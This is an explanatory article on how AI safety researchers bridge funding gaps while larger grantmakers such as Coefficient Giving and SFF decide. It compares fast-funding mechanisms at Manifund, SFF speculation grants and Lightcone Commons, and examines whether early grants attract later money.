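# Gap funding from fast AI safety funders while larger grantmakers decide

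## Why do AI safety researchers run out of money while waiting for a grant?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research, policy work and training people to do both. Many people in the field are independent researchers or work at small nonprofits, and they live on philanthropic grants that last from a few months to two years. Sometimes one grant ends before a funder has decided on the next. Gap funding, also called bridge funding, is a short-term grant that keeps a person or organisation working until the funder decides on the larger grant. It usually comes from a fast funder, which can decide within days or a few weeks, typically because a single person can approve a grant.

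A seed grant is the first outside money a project receives, whether or not a larger application is pending. It can also be a bridge grant, as when someone who has asked a large funder to pay for a new project takes $25,000 from a faster one to begin in the meantime. But a $25,000 pilot grant is not a bridge grant if no other application is pending, and a bridge grant to a five-year-old organisation is not a seed grant.

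### How a gap forms

Researchers run out of money when the wait for a grant is longer than their runway, which is the time a person or organisation can keep working on the money in hand. For example, a researcher with a six-month stipend from January 1 to June 30, 2026 might apply for a renewal on May 1, with two months of runway left. If the renewal takes four months, the new money arrives around September 1. The gap is the four-month wait minus the two-month runway, so the researcher goes without pay in July and August.

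Applying earlier would close the gap, but the researcher would have less work to show, and funders judge renewals largely on what the last grant produced. To allow for a four-month wait, the researcher would have to apply on March 1, after only two months of work. The problem is worst for short grants, because four months is two-thirds of a six-month stipend but only a sixth of a two-year one.

### Three grantmakers and their timetables

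Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. It mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork from publicly available figures, estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 grants and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally open a call to everyone. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research closed in April 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026. Individuals who want to study or change careers can still apply at any time through Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*.

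The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises donations from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, into fixed rounds. Everyone in a round applies by the same deadline, temporary evaluators assign values to the applications, and a method called the S-Process turns those values into recommended grants. SFF cannot recommend a grant for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives and administers the money on the researcher's behalf.

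That left many individuals with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to people and new projects and took applications all year. It closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the programme that housed it, has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also takes rolling applications. EA Funds says the typical grant is $10,000 to $150,000.

| Route | Applications | Published times |
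|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, ordinary grants | Mostly at the funder's initiative | 1–3 months to investigate (4–6 if complex), 1–2 weeks to approve, then a median of 22 to 76 days to pay |
| Coefficient Giving, career funding | Rolling | Aim of six weeks for a review |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Closed January 2026 | Aim of three weeks for an outline and three for a full proposal, then an investigation |
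| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Closed April 2025 | Aim of two weeks for an outline, then about two months from full proposal to decision |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fixed rounds | Six to eight months per round |
| Transformative AI Fund | Rolling | None yet |

An ordinary Coefficient Giving grant takes roughly two to four months for an individual or a US nonprofit, and four to six for a university outside the United States. These totals are rough because they add up the stages using a mix of typical ranges and medians. They also leave out any time an applicant waits before an investigator takes up the case, for which the process page gives no figure. A renewal requires a new investigation, though it is sometimes quicker.

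Applicants to SFF's main round in 2026 had to file by April 22, could expect recommendations in September, and would get their money between then and the end of the year, about five to eight months after the deadline. A researcher who applied on May 1 would have missed the deadline by nine days and had to wait for the next round. In an earlier year, one organisation asked SFF for up to $1.2 million, waited about five months for a decision, and got $90,000. It thought that year was unusually slow and remembered earlier waits of two to three months.

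The LTFF has a longer record, but its averages are a poor guide to how long any one applicant will wait. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean over its whole history to that point was 54 days, because a few people had waited a very long time. A later count across all of EA Funds' programmes gave a median of 20 days and a mean of 25, but it covered only applications filed in the previous 90 days, so it left out anyone who had waited longer than that. EA Funds conceded in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026) that some applicants had waited too long when its capacity was stretched. The successor fund has made speed a priority but has not committed to a response time. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), its staff warned that replies would be slower in the first months and promised figures in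 a quarterly report before the end of the year.

### Why decisions take so long

Grant decisions are slow mostly because funders have too few people to read the applications. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. Most of its managers had other jobs and gave the fund three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. Changing from three rounds a year to rolling applications was meant to help applicants, but it also gave the part-time managers hundreds of separate deadlines to track.

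SFF's evaluators had the same problem in 2026. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, TheZvi described a round with over 200 applications left after a first filter removed those without an initial endorsement. SFF officially allows each evaluator 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. It asks evaluators only to skim them all, but TheZvi reported spending more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still feeling "starved for time".

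Legal checks lengthen the wait after a grant is approved. Coefficient Giving generally recommends grants to a partner foundation, which carries out its own checks, rather than paying them itself. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits abroad, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. An older Open Philanthropy description gave about a month for this stage, and three to six months or more for especially complicated grants. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, so the money is close to certain by then.

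Legal constraints caused the LTFF the most difficulty with the kinds of grants that other funders avoided. Its outgoing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that many of the most exciting grants went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, and that these grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. These difficulties were one reason for closing the fund.

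Sometimes a grant is delayed because the funder likes the application but does not know whether it can pay. In mid-2023 the LTFF was spending about $1 million a month and had slightly less than that in reserve. It put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar on hold until it had raised more money. One person who applied in late April had heard nothing after four months and two emails, and learned the reason only after asking in public.

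Funders may also delay because each hopes another will pay first, a problem called donor chicken or funder chicken. Suppose two funders both think a $100,000 project is worth its full cost. If one pays, the other keeps $100,000 for its next-best project. Both therefore have a reason to wait, and the applicant gets no answer from either.

Eligibility rules can have much the same effect, even when funders aren't acting strategically. Coefficient Giving looks for career applicants who cannot find enough money elsewhere, and may turn down promising ones who have. In its governance call, it wrote that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders, but could still apply if those had rejected them. An applicant who follows that advice and is rejected elsewhere waits for two decisions in a row. The S-Process is a partial remedy because funders who want the same grant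 split its cost in proportion to what they are giving away. It is hard to say how much delay donor chicken causes. TheZvi, an experienced evaluator, expects poor coordination among incoming donors to waste a good deal of money, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

### Why more money need not mean shorter waits

Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving staff member. That much money would solve the problem the LTFF had in 2023, when it held back grants it wanted to make, but applicants would still have to wait for someone to read their applications. The staff member estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that when the organisation hires one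 person fewer, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

In the comments, someone who has evaluated grants for SFF doubted this. SFF brings in temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars in a month or two, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving, which has about $1 billion to give away, could not do the same for well-known organisations that still need money. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some of those organisations want a wider mix of donors, and some could use more money but not well enough to clear the bar. Others had received a grant fairly recently, and staff could not look into a new request from every grantee every few months. The rest were waiting for a renewal, with no one free to investigate them soon. Organisations in these last two groups can run into funding gaps while they wait.

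New staff will not spend all their time on that queue either. The same grantmaker expected probably more than half of the added staff time, at least on one team, to go to strategy and to finding founders for new projects. This work takes far more time per grant than answering applications. Coefficient Giving closed its governance call for this reason. That may well be a better use of grantmakers' limited time, but it leaves less of it for reviewing an application from someone whose stipend ends in June.

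The LTFF's outgoing lead thinks that, in spending billions well, noticing important ideas others have overlooked is harder than finding time to read applications, and doubts that full-time grantmaking teaches this skill. This view bears more on which grants get made than on how long applicants wait.

New funders could shorten the queue by adding evaluators as well as money. Lightcone Commons, launched in 2026, is a platform on which several donors share evaluators. It planned to make recommendations two months after its first deadline, August 23, and to run a round about every three months. But changing funders can also prolong the wait. The LTFF passed its open applications to the Commons where it had permission, and people who had already been waiting when the fund closed then faced a timetable running to late October.

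### What the wait costs

JJ Hepburn, who ran an organisation called AI Safety Support, has described how the money ran out while the LTFF was still deciding on a grant. Hepburn lost sleep and worried about whether another follow-up email would seem pushy. At some point Hepburn gave up without quite noticing, and would not have applied again even if the grant had come. The organisation closed. Other people then got in touch with similar stories, including some former grantees who had decided not to reapply and had left their projects or the field.

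As Hepburn acknowledges, one would expect people with these experiences to write to someone who has just shut down over funding, so their messages are little evidence of how common the experience is. By contrast, respondents to EA Funds' anonymous feedback form rated processing time 4.58 out of 5 on average, although EA Funds staff could not say what share of applicants had filled in the form. People who withdraw in frustration, or never apply again, seem unlikely to appear in either source.

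The less visible effects of a funding gap are easier to infer than to document. A researcher without pay can work for free, spend the summer applying for jobs, or take another job. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* mentions applicants who may choose a PhD or a secure job because money did not come in time. An organisation that cannot promise salaries beyond June may lose staff it took a year to find. New projects start late because nobody can responsibly hire on the basis of a pending application.

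Hepburn found uncertainty the worst part of waiting, and argued that "certainty is more important than speed". A decision on day 35 when the funder had promised day 30 does more harm than one on day 85 when it had promised day 90, because the second applicant could plan. Hepburn therefore wanted fixed rounds with decision dates that funders can easily meet. An LTFF grantmaker objected that some of the fund's most valuable grants needed very quick answers, and that applications vary so much in difficulty that a shared date would make easy cases wait for hard ones. Hepburn agreed that some cases need speed, and proposed that a separate service handle urgent requests.

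## How do fast funders cover the gap, and who bears the cost in the end?

Fast funders differ in how they treat an early grant once a larger one arrives. Through Manifund, a charity that runs a public website for grants, the early grant uses up part of one person's budget, whatever the recipient raises later. SFF and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, subtract the early grant from the larger one, making it an advance.

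### Manifund: the regrantor's budget pays

Manifund's regrantors are mostly AI safety researchers with other jobs, and each has a budget of donors' money to grant on their own judgement. A regrantor recommends an amount for a project, and Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's purposes. In urgent cases, Manifund can get the money to the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. The regrantor's decision takes additional time, but Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors, has reached decisions in under a week, according to Manifund.

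Regrantors in the 2025 programme had budgets of $100,000 or more each. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, by June 2026 they had made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, out of a total budget of $2.1 million. The average grant was about $14,000. Only five of the grants, to two projects, have "bridge funding" in their titles, totalling $168,000, or about 8% of the money. Some others served much the same purpose without using the term. Apart Research, which helps newcomers around the world publish AI safety research, appealed for urgent support because its funding was due to end in June 2025. Four regrantors gave it $115,000 that month, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo.

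Suppose a regrantor gives a researcher $50,000, and Coefficient Giving then awards the same researcher $200,000. The regrantor doesn't get the $50,000 back, so the donors who funded the regrantor's budget bear that cost. The researcher may end up with $250,000, unless Coefficient Giving reduces its award to account for the regrantor's grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* proposes top-ups for regrantors who make exciting grants, but Manifund's donors would fund these, not the larger funder.

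Manifund would rather not pay for things that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. When it announced the 2025 programme, it steered regrantors towards small projects that the big funders had not noticed, and left the annual budgets of established organisations to Open Philanthropy and SFF. Gap funding doesn't fit this approach well, because an applicant waiting for a larger funder's decision is already known to that funder. But Manifund also counts speed as one of regranting's strengths and gives regrantors wide discretion, so regrantors do make some gap grants.

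### Two bridges in detail

The largest was for Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney founded by Sean Peters, a software engineer. The group had already received $73,000 through Manifund in two grants from Joel Becker, a regrantor. Becker works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Lyptus used the money to produce a study of AI hacking ability, published in April 2026. The study used METR's method, which rates AI systems by how long human experts take to do the tasks the systems can complete, and drew on the work of ten security professionals. By the time it was published, the group had overspent and had no money left.

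Lyptus asked for $100,000 to keep its team together for two months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay for three staff, two months | $50,000 |
| Back pay for the founder, February to mid-April 2026 | $20,000 |
| Reserve | $10,000 |
| Use of AI models | $5,000 |
| Travel | $5,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | $5,000 |
| Computing infrastructure | $3,000 |
| Software subscriptions | $2,000 |

Peters had covered the gap until then by drawing on personal savings to finish the project, which Becker thought a shame. The grant's back pay moved that cost to Manifund's donors.

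Becker recommended the full amount and told Lyptus that it had asked for too little. The group wanted time to plan its next projects carefully before making larger requests, but Becker did not want it to spend that time fundraising and suggested starting the conversation at $500,000. Peters replied the same day with six-month budgets of $300,000 and $600,000. Becker then added the last $50,000 in the Manifund budget and wrote to other funders on the group's behalf. At the rate in the original request, the extra money would pay the three staff for another two months.

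Lyptus therefore received $150,000 from Becker, half of its smaller six-month budget. *Where regrantors give* lists no other contributor to the appeal. Becker could decide quickly because METR colleagues knew the field and had looked closely at the group's work. But one regrantor's budget could not pay for the larger plan Becker had encouraged, and Becker could not give more because nothing replenishes that budget when a bridge grant succeeds.

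Lyptus planned to use the two months of bridge funding to register as a charity and prepare larger applications, so its wait for a larger grantmaker's decision would start only as that funding ran out. Coefficient Giving's ordinary process takes months, so a group in this position may well need a second round of bridge funding.

The other project was much smaller. TransformerLens (2025) is a free software library that researchers use to study the inner workings of language models. In mid-2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for $10,000 to work on it for two months, plus $3,000 for a junior contributor. Raising $30,000 in total would have supported Meyer for the rest of the year. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who is also a regrantor, had suggested that Meyer apply, and gave the full $13,000. Nanda disclosed having created the library and said that several of Nanda's own projects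 would benefit from the work. Two other regrantors added $3,000 and $2,000, bringing the total to $18,000.

The two months were meant to get a new version of the library ready for outsiders to test. The main change was a module that would let researchers load almost any model without rewriting it by hand. Meyer later reported that a test version was out and that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", without naming the funder. TransformerLens has since released the finished version with the new module, and still lists Meyer as a maintainer, now alongside Jonah Larson. The grant achieved its aim, but it is less clear that it was a bridge in the strict sense, because Meyer mentioned no larger application in the request.

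Manifund has also covered gaps that had little to do with grant decisions. In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, so that Long could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded a research organisation, Eleos AI, a year later.

### SFF speculation grants: an advance on the next round

SFF applicants use the same form to ask for a speculation grant and to enter the next S-Process round, so each request comes with a larger application. A speculation grant is an early grant approved by one person, whom SFF calls a speculator. According to SFF (2025), about 40 speculators had budgets of roughly $500,000 each in February 2025, or $20 million in all, up from $4 million when the scheme began. All the money comes from Tallinn. A speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, but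 SFF sets no deadline for a reply.

Applicants get no shortcut on paperwork, since they still have to submit a full application for the round's evaluators to judge. When the round ends, SFF deducts the early money. If an applicant has already received $Y and the round recommends $Z in total, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y),

meaning Z − Y or zero, whichever is larger. For an early grant of $50,000, the result depends on the round as follows:

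| Round recommends (Z) | Further payment | Total received | Paid beyond the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The applicant receives the speculation grant or the round's recommendation, whichever is larger. If the recommendation is larger, the speculation grant doesn't increase the total, but part of the money arrives months earlier. If the recommendation is smaller, the applicant keeps the full speculation grant and Tallinn bears the cost of the difference. SFF put these excess payments at $590,000 in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. That is small compared with the speculators' $20 million in budgets, though they may not have spent it all.

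The deduction settles what Tallinn pays, but it does not refill the speculator's budget. SFF does that separately, according to how valuable the next round's evaluators think the grant was. In SFF's own example, a speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. The refill then takes three steps:

1. SFF works out the value of Alice's grant from the evaluators' judgements, on a scale where the best dollar in the round is worth $1 and every other dollar is worth $1 or less. The $50,000 comes out at $33,000.
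2. Tallinn decides how much to put into refilling all the speculators' budgets. In the example, this is three times the combined value of their grants on the same scale.
3. SFF adds 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 to Alice's remaining $150,000, which makes $249,000.

Alice never receives this money personally. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far SFF plans to follow Alice's advice. If Alice is also an evaluator in the round, SFF leaves out Alice's valuations when it scores the grant.

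Alice's new budget depends as much on the multiplier as on the score. If Tallinn had set the multiplier at one, Alice would have ended with $183,000. Alice would have needed a multiplier of about 1.5 to break even. Whenever Tallinn puts in more than the speculators granted, their combined budgets grow, so even a grant that evaluators rate as only moderately good can leave a speculator with more to spend. A speculator who wants a bigger budget does best by backing projects that evaluators will rate highly in the next round. Alice can still support projects that the evaluators are likely to dismiss, but will have less to give away next time.

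Besides covering gaps, speculation grants give applicants a way into the round. An applicant needs one to be guaranteed consideration, although evaluators can also admit applications without one. These grants were the initial endorsement that reduced the number of applications in the 2026 round. Some may therefore go to organisations with plenty of runway that mainly need a place in the round. Speculators can wait until 14 days after the round's deadline to make grants, so they can see who else has applied. For the 2026 round, the last routine speculation grants would have come around May 6, about four months before the September recommendations.

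### Lightspeed Grants: one round in 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 to bring the same approach to more applicants. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, had helped design the speculation grants, and Tallinn was again the main funder. Individuals could apply without finding a fiscal sponsor first, and the form was meant to take one or two hours. Applicants could expect an answer within 60 days, or within 14 if they opted into "venture grants". SFF's speculators funded these faster grants out of their existing SFF budgets. The round's evaluators later scored the grants to raise or lower the speculators' budgets.

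The round received about 600 requests totaling around $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant got the most they could use. Habryka thought that $15 million to $20 million of this met the standard of earlier SFF and LTFF grants. The round started with a $5 million budget and eventually paid out about $10 million, after more money arrived and Lightcone reversed some rejections.

Venture grants, the fast option, also did not provide many applicants with money to live on. More than 200 had applied for both a venture grant and the full round. In late July, Lightcone told them that the time for venture grants was over and that any money would now come through the full round, with decisions expected around August 14. Habryka says everyone had at least heard within two weeks whether they would get a venture grant.

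Lightcone never ran a second round, partly because nobody would pay for running one. For the first round, it had paid five evaluators $20,000 honoraria and used about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's. Habryka estimated that regular rounds would need around $500,000 a year for operations. But Open Philanthropy had said it would fund Lightcone only for its work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that as well. Lightcone was also facing a lawsuit from FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, which made it a bad time to give away millions of dollars.

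### Lightcone Commons: other donors repay the advance

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka also runs, charges for the work that Lightspeed had struggled to fund. Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. At the standard 3%, the platform would receive $450,000 to $750,000, about what he had thought Lightspeed needed for a year.

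For projects that cannot wait for a quarterly round, a donor can give a budget to a direct grantor, who may approve grants alone and immediately. The donor decides how thoroughly each grant is checked before the money goes out, from a personal review to no check beyond the grantor's decision. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the rest.

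For a project that does well in the round, this has the same effect as SFF's deduction, but the cost can fall on different donors. Tallinn funds SFF's speculation grants and also receives the recommendation from which SFF deducts them, so one donor pays for both. A Lightcone Commons round can have many donors, and those who back the project there repay an advance that may have come from only one of them.

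Suppose two donors with equal budgets both want a project to have $40,000, and one has already advanced it $10,000 through a direct grantor. In the round, each donor puts in $20,000. Of the combined $40,000, $30,000 goes to the project and $10,000 goes back to the grantor's budget, so each donor has paid $20,000 overall. Without the repayment, they would have split only the remaining $30,000, and the early donor would have paid $25,000 in total while the other paid $15,000. The repayment rule therefore removes one of the main reasons for donor chicken, at least when both donors use the platform and the project gets enough money in the round.

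If the round gives the project nothing, the grantor's budget and the donor who filled it bear the cost. If a direct grantor advances $50,000 and the round allocates only $30,000, the budget is still $20,000 short. Habryka encourages donors to refund part of the cost when a project narrowly misses out, and to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out well. But each donor decides whether to do this, whereas SFF has a formula, so direct grantors on Lightcone Commons have less assurance than SFF's speculators that they will be compensated for a good but unlucky choice.

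Much of the money still comes from familiar sources. For the first round, Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and the LTFF about $2 million. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had confirmed that the round's grants were decided. Habryka had warned that direct grants would be limited in this round, but hoped that in later rounds most successful applicants would receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. These grants may be harder to follow than Manifund's, which are public by default. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, donors choose whether to publish their grants.

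The need for such advances depends on how often the rounds run. Anyone who just missed the first deadline had to wait five months, until about January 23, 2027. When a reader of the launch announcement complained that this was slower than other major grantmakers, Habryka replied that the early cut-off applied only to the first round and that later waits would average about two months. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions typically taking two to three weeks. At that speed, a researcher with two months of funding left could apply to the main round and get an answer before the money ran out.

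## Does gap funding bring in money from larger grantmakers?

Fast funders hope that an early grant, besides covering a few months' pay, will lead larger funders to give the project money they would not otherwise have given. This effect is known as crowding in. The grant might also replace money that a larger funder would have given anyway, which is known as displacement.

### Four ways an early grant could attract a larger one

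An early grant can keep a project going until a larger funder can judge it. Joel Becker had this kind of problem in mind when he funded five weeks of research by Rob Long in 2023. In remarks republished by Manifund, Becker called it "preposterous" that a leading expert on AI consciousness was unsure whether even to ask for a desk, access to AI models and a tiny amount of engineering time.

The grant can also pay for research results, so that a larger funder can judge findings instead of a plan. Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, began as a six-month project to find out whether its approach worked. In its Manifund application, the group predicted that this would be enough time to produce evidence confirming that the research programme was viable.

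A respected backer's choice may persuade funders who have little time to investigate. Zvi Mowshowitz, an SFF evaluator, had well over 100 applications to assess in 2024. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), he reported feeling most confident when someone he trusted was on a project or vouched for it, or when its past work was clearly excellent. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he told donors with local knowledge that their gifts provide "social proof" to others. SFF builds this signal into its rules. In 2024, $10,000 in speculation grants was enough to guarantee an applicant a place in the main round.

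But some evaluators are less inclined to fund a project when its merits are easy to see. Mowshowitz gave direct alignment research lower priority in the 2024 round, partly because other donors could recognise its value. If an endorsement makes a project look safe to fund, this kind of evaluator could leave it to other donors.

A first payment might also end donor chicken, in which each funder waits for the others to pay. Manifund (2026) blames this standoff for making fundraising "a slog", and Mowshowitz tells donors who always insist on being the funder of last resort to stop. A small bridge grant has a limited effect, though, because if a project needs $200,000 and one funder pays $50,000, the others can still wait for each other to pay the remaining $150,000.

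### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's main evidence is the history of Timaeus. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, its first funding, and SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn. Timaeus received two grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which received $160 million in Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far.

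Manifund asked what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup and they had bought shares in it:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, which Manifund treats as a single funding round.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
3. $32 million divided by $599,700 is a 53-fold return.
4. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting since it began.

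The 20% is a guess, which Manifund considers cautious. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving. Resolution also lists Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, among its founders.

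Manifund also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year, so its value would have grown in proportion to the money it raised. But a startup usually issues new shares when it raises money, which shrinks the stakes of earlier investors. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in new shares in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake.

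The size of the grant is uncertain too. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own figures | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Count only the $108 million base | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
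| Credit Timaeus with 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| New shares each year, as above | 27-fold | $3.9 million |

A deeper problem is that Resolution's $160 million grant is money Coefficient Giving is spending on research that mostly hasn't happened yet, rather than a return an investor can keep or spend again. Manifund's regrantors did back a group that later became part of something very large, but the calculation doesn't show how much of the later money depended on their support.

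### Did the early grants cause the later ones?

The timing gives some reason to doubt that Timaeus's Manifund regrant brought in money from SFF. When Timaeus applied to Manifund, it had already sent similar, somewhat broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, so the regrant was a seed grant that also served as a bridge. SFF's money also arrived before the group's first progress update, Timaeus (2024), so the results in that update cannot explain SFF's decision. The regrantors' reputations might have helped. One of them was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Mowshowitz later cited Hubinger's praise when recommending Timaeus to donors, but Hubinger could have praised the group without funding it.

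The founder, Jesse Hoogland, makes a more modest claim than Manifund, saying the money made a real difference because "we could start months earlier than we otherwise would have". This suggests that Timaeus would have started anyway, and that the regrant mainly let it start sooner. Manifund argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable, citing AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. That holds only if the early start still has the project further along when those months matter, which is hard to know for a project that began in 2023.

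Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025), a grant record from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, dates $1,557,000 of Coefficient Giving's funding to January 2025, 17 months after the regrant. By then Timaeus had received further grants and built a research record. The early grant may have helped it build that record, but so may SFF's larger one.

A later appeal went less well. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund to extend its runway from six months to about a year, and received $80,680, about 12%. Timaeus reported in its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* that it had not attempted all four proposed projects, partly because of the shortfall. It kept going with grants from larger funders (the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF), which paid for most of its runway.

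Manifund's other successes raise similar questions. Long called the five weeks of pay "absolutely clutch" and went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. The grant may have kept Long in the field, but it did not support Long while either funder considered an application from Eleos AI, which did not yet exist.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, received $335,000 from three regrantors between August and December 2023. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already provided $2 million, so the regrants cannot have brought in that money. Manifund acknowledges that this timing makes the case less exciting, but it still estimates a tenfold return, based on the roughly $20 million it thinks Apollo's company raised in 2026.

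Manifund chose these examples by asking an AI assistant to rank its past grants in hindsight, then listing the top five and the eighth as hits. It argues that a few successes can prove the programme's worth because giving is "hits-based", meaning that a small number of grants produce most of the value. That is a reasonable way to judge a portfolio, but the list is weak evidence that early grants brought in later funding. It leaves out projects that got early money and then failed to raise more, and projects that regrantors turned down but larger funders supported anyway.

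### Experiments with seed money elsewhere

Economists have tested more directly, in other fields, whether early funding attracts more money. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), John List and David Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households asking them to help buy computers for a research centre at the University of Central Florida. They told different households that seed money already covered 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost. Households told 67% gave nearly six times as much in total as those told 10%. More of them gave, and their average gift was larger.

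Because the economists assigned the letters at random, the difference is good evidence that announcing more seed money caused people to give more. But the households were making small gifts towards a fixed target and had little reason to investigate the project, whereas a grantmaker considering a $500,000 award can examine the work, speak to the team and change the size of the grant. The experiment supports the general idea that early money can attract more money, but its sixfold figure is weak evidence of how much gap funding would influence Coefficient Giving or SFF.

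Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) is closer to the AI safety case. Howell studied small companies that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare companies that narrowly won with similar ones that narrowly lost. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The effect was greater for companies short of money.

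Howell found that the grants probably helped mainly because companies used the money to build and test prototypes, which gave investors something to judge, and less because winning signalled quality. This supports the argument that early grants pay for results. It offers less support for a two-month bridge that keeps a team together while it writes applications, which may produce few new results. Philanthropic funders may also reduce their grants by the amount another funder has given, whereas venture capitalists buy a share of a company and so have little reason to invest $150,000 less because the government has given it $150,000.

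### When the larger funder subtracts the bridge

Suppose a project receives a $50,000 bridge grant while a larger funder considers giving it $200,000. The effect of the bridge depends on what the larger funder would have done without it:

| Larger funder's behaviour | Larger grant | Project's total | Extra money because of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $200,000 with or without the bridge | $200,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
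| Subtracts the bridge from its planned $200,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Gives $200,000 only because the bridge kept the project alive | $200,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

If the larger funder subtracts the bridge grant from its own, the project gets money sooner but no more in total. The larger funder then has $50,000 left for its next-best project, so the fast funder has in effect funded that project instead. Even a total of $250,000 wouldn't prove that the bridge grant brought in the larger funder's money, because the project would receive the same total if the larger funder had needed no persuading.

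At least one organisation has described losing money this way, in an anonymous account that a reader posted in 2024 under an annual review by Open Philanthropy. The organisation was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 or early 2023 when it received $200,000 in SFF speculation grants. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the organisation's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. The organisation understood why Open Philanthropy did not want to pay the full amount, but thought it wrong to subtract every dollar without talking to SFF. It also wished it had made clear that not all of the SFF money was restricted to the programme Open Philanthropy was funding.

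The reader had first accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had already promised. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that it was generally bad to subtract another funder's whole contribution after agreeing to fund something. The reader later apologised for getting the order of events wrong. The principle would not have applied to this grantee, because its SFF money arrived before Open Philanthropy had agreed to anything.

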